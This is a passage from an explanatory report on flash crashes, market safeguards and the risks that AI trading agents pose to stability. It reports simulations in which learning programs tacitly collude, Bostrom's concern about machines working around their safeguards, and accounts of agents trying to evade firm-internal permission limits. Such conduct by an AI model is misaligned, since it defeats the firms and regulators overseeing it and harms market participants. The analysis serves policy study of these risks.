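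*Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates n at 0.75 for bitcoin. It assumes that the effects of a price change fade exponentially, as Filimonov and Sornette did in 2012, so the same objection applies. Feedback is clearly present in these markets, but nobody has a measure of it reliable enough for an exchange to use in deciding when to stop trading.

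### Perrow on coupling and complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a more general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly, with little slack in which to stop. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot understand in time.

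Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, will occasionally have serious accidents however careful their operators are. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, a mistake in one department rarely reaches another before somebody notices.

Electronic markets are both tightly coupled and complex. In the two-market example, a higher cross-market ratio means tighter coupling. The one-cent trades of 2010 show the complexity, since they happened only because market orders, stub quotes and the withdrawal of ordinary buyers coincided.

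Perrow warned that a safeguard is also a new part that can interact with the others. Engineers had added a metal plate to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

On 6 May 2010, CME's trading pause may have set off safeguards at trading firms on a small scale. The CFTC and SEC staffs learned from interviews that several accounts of the most active E-mini traders stopped trading within seconds of the pause and returned only later. Repeated pauses also slowed the recovery of ETFs in August 2015, and faulty price bands stopped trading in about 40 stocks in June 2024.

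Safeguards can still make markets safer. Correctly set price bands prevent one-cent trades in ordinary shares, and a halt loosens the coupling between markets if orders are held until it ends. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict how many accidents a system should have. Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed much of this record to constant training and overlapping checks.

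### Bostrom on safeguards installed in advance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the Flash Crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of machines far more intelligent than people. He notes that simple programs can have complicated effects when they interact, and that a program keeps following its instructions after the assumption behind them has failed. In 2010, that assumption was that high trading volume meant a liquid market.

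Bostrom adds that automation also helped end the crash. CME had foreseen that trouble could develop too quickly for people to respond, so it had installed an automatic pause. He sees this as a small preview of a problem with superintelligent machines, which may also require automatic safeguards installed in advance.

The speed of the crash supports his view, because the last chain of stop orders ended before a person could have reacted. CME's safeguard had also worked before. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, it paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis in autumn 2008.

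But CME had foreseen only part of the problem, since it designed the pause for chains of stop orders, not for large falls in general. People also had to restart trading at many firms and choose which trades to cancel. The comparison with superintelligence is weaker still, because Bostrom worries about machines that might work around their safeguards, whereas the programs trading the E-mini could not make CME's computer match their orders during the pause.

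## AI trading agents and more tightly linked markets

The programs that traded on 6 May 2010 followed rules written by people. Trading firms can now also use programs that learn their own rules, and agents that read the news and operate other software. An AI trading agent is a program that uses a learned model to choose and carry out trades with little human direction. Such agents could weaken some of the conditions that have made it possible to stop flash events, and strengthen others.

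### Written rules, learned rules and language models

A fixed-rule program does what its programmer specified, so anyone who read the 9% rule in Waddell & Reed's program could have worked out that it would sell three times as fast if volume tripled.

Other programs learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a score such as its profit, and gradually favours actions that scored well. In 2017, JPMorgan began using such a system to carry out customers' share orders. The customer decides what to buy, and the system decides how to split the order and when to send each piece. The system stores what it has learned across a large set of numbers, so it is hard to predict how it will act in unfamiliar conditions. Flash events are rare, so past trading gives it few examples to learn from.

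An agent built on a language model can take an instruction in plain English, look up prices, read a company's results and send an order through other software. It usually needs a second or more to respond. The last chain of stop orders in 2010 took about half a second, so such an agent would have been too slow to take part. But language models also write code, and a mistake in that code could end up in a program that trades in microseconds.

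### What firms let AI do in 2026

Few firms let AI agents trade on their own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, published a survey of AI use in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting planned uses.

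JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not let their AI agents make trading decisions on their own, according to *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a report from London by the Vietnamese news agency TTXVN. Hong Kong may be slightly further along. Its securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of respondents used agents and another 25% were piloting them, in some cases for tasks related to trading.

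The surveys suggest that AI agents have had little chance to cause or stop a flash event. But the firms described their own practices, and a firm that lets an agent trade may not want to disclose it. The evidence on how these agents might behave comes mainly from simulations and experiments.

Firms already depend on the same suppliers. In the British survey, the three largest cloud computing providers accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest AI model providers for 54%. These figures are based on contracts rather than trades, so they don't measure how much of a market would stop if one supplier failed. Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems.

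### Programs that learn not to compete

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which programs learn by trading against one another. It has one asset, a few programs that know the asset's value, other investors who trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker that sets the price. Each program keeps a table of how much long-run profit it expects from each order size in each market condition. After every round it updates the entry for the order it has just sent:

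new estimate = old estimate + a × (profit + d × best estimate for the next round − old estimate)

Here a is the speed of learning and d is the weight on future profit. If a is 0.1, d is 0.95, the profit is $4, and the old estimate and the best estimate for the next round are both $10, the new estimate is $10.35.

The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to earn more than they would have by competing. As a simplified example of what they had to gain, suppose two programs know that a share trading at $100 is worth $101. Every 100 shares they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

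| Program A buys | Program B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | $100.50 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 3,500 | 2,500 | $100.60 | $1,400 | $1,000 |
| 3,500 | 3,500 | $100.70 | $1,050 | $1,050 |

Each program has an incentive to buy 3,500 shares, but both do better if both buy fewer. When they do, the price also ends up further from the share's true value.

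Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which programs came to trade less aggressively. In some simulated markets, they learned to trade gently as long as the price suggested that the others were doing the same, and to trade aggressively for a while when it did not. In other markets, they traded gently because of a flaw in how they all learned. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck would lower its estimate of the profit from large orders and stop placing them, so it never got the results that would have shown they were usually profitable.

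TTXVN reports that this behaviour reduced liquidity and widened mispricing, and calls these ideal conditions for a flash crash. The simulation measured profits and prices in ordinary trading and did not include a crash, so it doesn't show that these conditions lead to one. The concern is still reasonable, because a given sale can push the price further when the order book is thinner. But the simulated market had a fixed set of informed traders, who could practise over a very large number of similar rounds. In a real market, another firm could buy the share at $100.50 and take the profit the first two had left, and conditions might change before the programs settled into a pattern.

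### Copying others and reacting alike

In a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a task that economists had given to finance professionals. In the task, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders take turns. Each sees the earlier trades and the current price, receives a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

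Suppose the first two traders receive good clues and buy. The price rises from 50 to 70 and then to about 84. The third trader receives a bad clue, which cancels out one of the good ones, and should therefore value the asset at 70 and sell. If the third trader instead buys because the first two did, that is herding.

The language models followed their own clues more often than the people had and copied earlier trades less. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI trading advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But in some versions of the task, the models still herded when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit and following the others was the profitable choice.

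The experiment is less reassuring about agents that react alike without copying anyone, because it gives each trader a separate clue. Each clue has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the chance that ten traders all get wrong clues is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If ten agents take the same clue from one news feed, the chance that all ten are misled is 30%. The task also differs from a flash event because traders act one at a time, nobody has borrowed money, and the order book cannot run out of orders.

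Central banks have begun to study how AI agents come to act alike. *Project Logos* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), announces a simulation by BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models and fixed-rule programs will manage portfolios under the same conditions, and the researchers will study what makes their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test how agents behave under stress and which interventions change that behaviour.

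Project Logos is about how managers divide money between assets, not about orders that arrive milliseconds apart, so it may be more useful for understanding slow sell-offs, such as the British gilt crisis of 2022, than flash events. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* describes a simulator whose investors have beliefs and goals and respond to social signals. The simulator seems better suited to studying how rumours spread among investors than why market makers stop quoting.

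### What officials have warned about

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded in similar ways to the same triggers (*Agents of change*, speech at a European Central Bank forum, 2026). She thought the danger would be greater if agents' goals drifted from those their firms had set or from the goals of public policy. She also said a person was unlikely to be able to check everything agents do.

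Breeden said simulations could explore whether agents' goals should include public-policy aims, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose such a switch or say who would control it.

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had raised similar concerns earlier in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), which discusses trading agents based on deep learning. The news site FIN summarises his two worries as brittle, highly correlated markets and agents whose incentives conflict with the public good. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank did not yet see systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

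*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity. He did not call for new regulations. Legal 500 reports that he saw AI agents as a new form of an old problem, in which someone delegates a task to an agent whose aims differ from their own. He wanted firms to ensure that their agents complied with existing rules.

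Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr listed similar risks that month, including herding, collusion and manipulation by programs that teach themselves. He also worried that authorised agents could speed up a bank run by moving customers' money so fast, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

These officials were describing things that could happen but that they had not observed. The Bank of England told MPs in its April 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly.

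### Faster bargain hunters with the same data

AI could help most with judging value. An agent could read the news, add up the value of a fund's holdings and compare prices on other exchanges within seconds, while people in 2010 needed minutes. Agents with money and permission to buy might have bought the Vanguard fund long before it fell to 15 cents.

Firms rarely give that permission. If a person has to approve each trade, a purchase may still take minutes, so human oversight slows bargain hunters as well as sellers. A firm could approve some purchases in advance, for example by letting its agent spend up to $5 million on any broad fund that trades more than 10% below the value of its holdings. The agent would still have to verify the value of those holdings.

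Shared models are a problem if they cause many buyers to make the same mistake. In the earlier example with nine market makers, the discount is 10 cents. If each uses a different model and one stops quoting because its model mishandles a delayed price, the discount rises to about 11 cents. If six of the nine use that model, only three keep quoting, and the discount rises to 25 cents.

Agents built on the same model may trade differently, since one may have instructions to buy cheap shares and another to reduce risk. Different software can also behave alike, as in 2010, when the fall in the index stopped many firms' trading programs at almost the same time.

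Shared data may therefore matter as much as shared models. A wider variety of trading models would not have corrected the faulty price bands of June 2024. Agents that read the news faster could also spread an error like the false tariff headline of April 2025 sooner, though they would read the denial sooner as well.

### Money to buy and hold

A buyer with no money can do little with a better estimate of value. In the gilt crisis of 2022, an AI agent could have worked out that forced sales were pushing prices too low, but an indebted fund would still have had to sell. Forced liquidation works the same way whether a person or an AI chose the position.

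AI could affect how many investors get into that situation at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets already borrow heavily for similar trades. If agents at several firms discover the same profitable trade, more funds may have to sell together when it goes wrong. But a fund that is forced to sell is more likely to find another fund able to buy if agents discover a wider variety of trades. Nobody yet knows which effect would be larger.

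### Halts in markets with more links

Price bands and trading halts apply to orders whether a person, a fixed-rule program or an AI agent sends them. Sellers cannot change these limits, however sophisticated they are, or avoid them by trading faster, because the limits take effect automatically.

An AI agent may be able to evade limits set inside its trading firm, because it may have access to the software that enforces them. TTXVN reports that Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at the trading firm Jane Street, described agents' attempts to get around limits on their permissions as a serious security problem. Limits enforced by an exchange's matching computer are harder to evade because the computer doesn't belong to the trading firm.

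An agent can also get around a halt legally by trading something similar elsewhere. If an exchange pauses a fund that tracks the S&P 500, the agent might sell E-minis, a similar fund or a tokenised version of the shares. People and fixed-rule programs already make some of these substitutions. An agent with broad instructions to cut risk might find others, such as selling a currency that usually falls with US shares.

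In the earlier two-market example, total sales would double from 10 to 20 if faster substitution raised the cross-market ratio from 0.3 to 0.35. But links between markets also bring in buyers. Agents with enough capital to keep arbitrage going could make a break like the one between futures and funds in 2010 less likely.

AI might also shorten the time firms stay out of the market when a person has to approve the restart, as in the sterling crash of 2016. An agent could check the data feeds, calculate the firm's losses and prepare a report in the first few seconds, so the person would only have to decide whether to resume trading.

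### Undoing trades and paying losses

Whether a trade can be cancelled depends on the venue's rules and on what has happened to the asset since the trade, not on whether a person or an AI agent sent the order. An exchange could cancel either one's purchase at one cent, but a bad trade at a believable price would normally stand, as most of Knight Capital's did in 2012. British regulators said in October 2026 that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the business that deploys it, according to Legal 500.

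Agents would make trades harder to cancel if they resold assets or moved them to other platforms within seconds. The danger is greater with instant settlement, which central banks are also developing for payments between currencies. PostTrade 360's *BIS and major central banks deliver unified ledger for wholesale cross-border payments* describes a prototype that could run around the clock. A rule that delayed withdrawals for a few hours would protect against both people and agents who move assets quickly.

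AI trading would not change when clearing houses collect the day's losses, but something like the bank runs that Barr described could drain a broker's cash sooner. If customers' AI agents all responded to a price fall by withdrawing their money, the broker might run short before the price recovered.

### Who would pull the kill switch

A kill switch normally cancels a trader's unfilled orders and blocks new ones. It doesn't undo completed trades or sell what the trader already owns. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use trading programs to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, on every venue they are connected to. EU venues must also be able to cancel a member's orders.

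In a survey of 300 banking leaders reported in IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), 42% said they had no defined kill switch for AI models that crossed preset limits. The survey was about credit, treasury and risk decisions rather than trading in particular. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI systems, helped produce it.

Several organisations could stop part of the trading in a market-wide emergency.

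| Who acts | What they could stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| A trading firm | its own orders on all venues | other firms' agents with the same fault |
| A futures or stock exchange | trading on its own venue | trading in substitutes elsewhere |
| The SEC | trading on all US stock exchanges | currencies, most crypto trading and foreign markets |
| An AI company | agents that use its model over the internet | agents that run on a firm's own computers, and orders already in the book |

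The SEC's power to suspend all trading on a US stock exchange is too slow for a flash event, because the SEC can use it only after the president confirms that they do not disapprove. The automatic circuit breaker for US shares is much faster, so a new switch would add little there unless it could remove the faulty agents and let everyone else keep trading.

That would require venues to know which agents were faulty. EU rules require orders to carry a code for the program that made the decision, but the code doesn't show which company's AI model the program uses. Regulators would need a register linking the two. They would also need to find the fault quickly. Knight's staff had access to their own servers and still took about 45 minutes to stop the orders.

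An AI company could act without such a register by switching off its model. But its customers' waiting orders would stay in the order book unless other software cancelled them. The company would also switch off agents that were buying at low prices, and it probably could not tell which ones they were.

Currency trading would be the hardest to stop because no authority can halt all its platforms. Halting only some of them could repeat the trouble that CME's pause in sterling futures may have caused in 2016.

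### Hedges left half-finished

Suppose an agent has bought $50 million of shares and plans to hedge them by selling $50 million of index futures. A kill switch blocks its orders after it has sold $20 million of futures, leaving the firm with $30 million of unhedged shares. If the market falls 4% before the firm can trade again, the firm loses $1.2 million on those shares.

One remedy is to let firms send only orders that reduce their positions. But a futures exchange may see only a firm's futures, not the shares they hedge. Suppose the firm has already sold $20 million of futures and wants to sell another $30 million to hedge its shares. To the exchange, this looks like a larger bet on a fall, so a simple rule would block the order even though it would make the firm safer. The stock exchange would let the firm sell $30 million of shares instead, but that would add to the selling there.

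A better rule would be based on the firm's position in both markets. The broker or bank that finances the trades might have that information, as might a clearing house that handles both shares and futures. If a firm uses several brokers, each might see only part of the position. Regulators could ask firms to keep a separate, simple program to finish hedges after the main agent stops, with a fixed limit on how much it can trade. A person could finish the hedges by hand, but would struggle if the agent had hundreds of positions.

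Restarting trading would also be difficult. If 100 firms each had $30 million of futures left to sell, they would have $3 billion to sell in total, about three-quarters of Waddell & Reed's sale in 2010. An auction before trading resumed would match firms that needed to sell with firms that needed to buy. But agents that had reacted alike before the stop would more likely be on the same side, and the auction would then need other buyers with money to spend.
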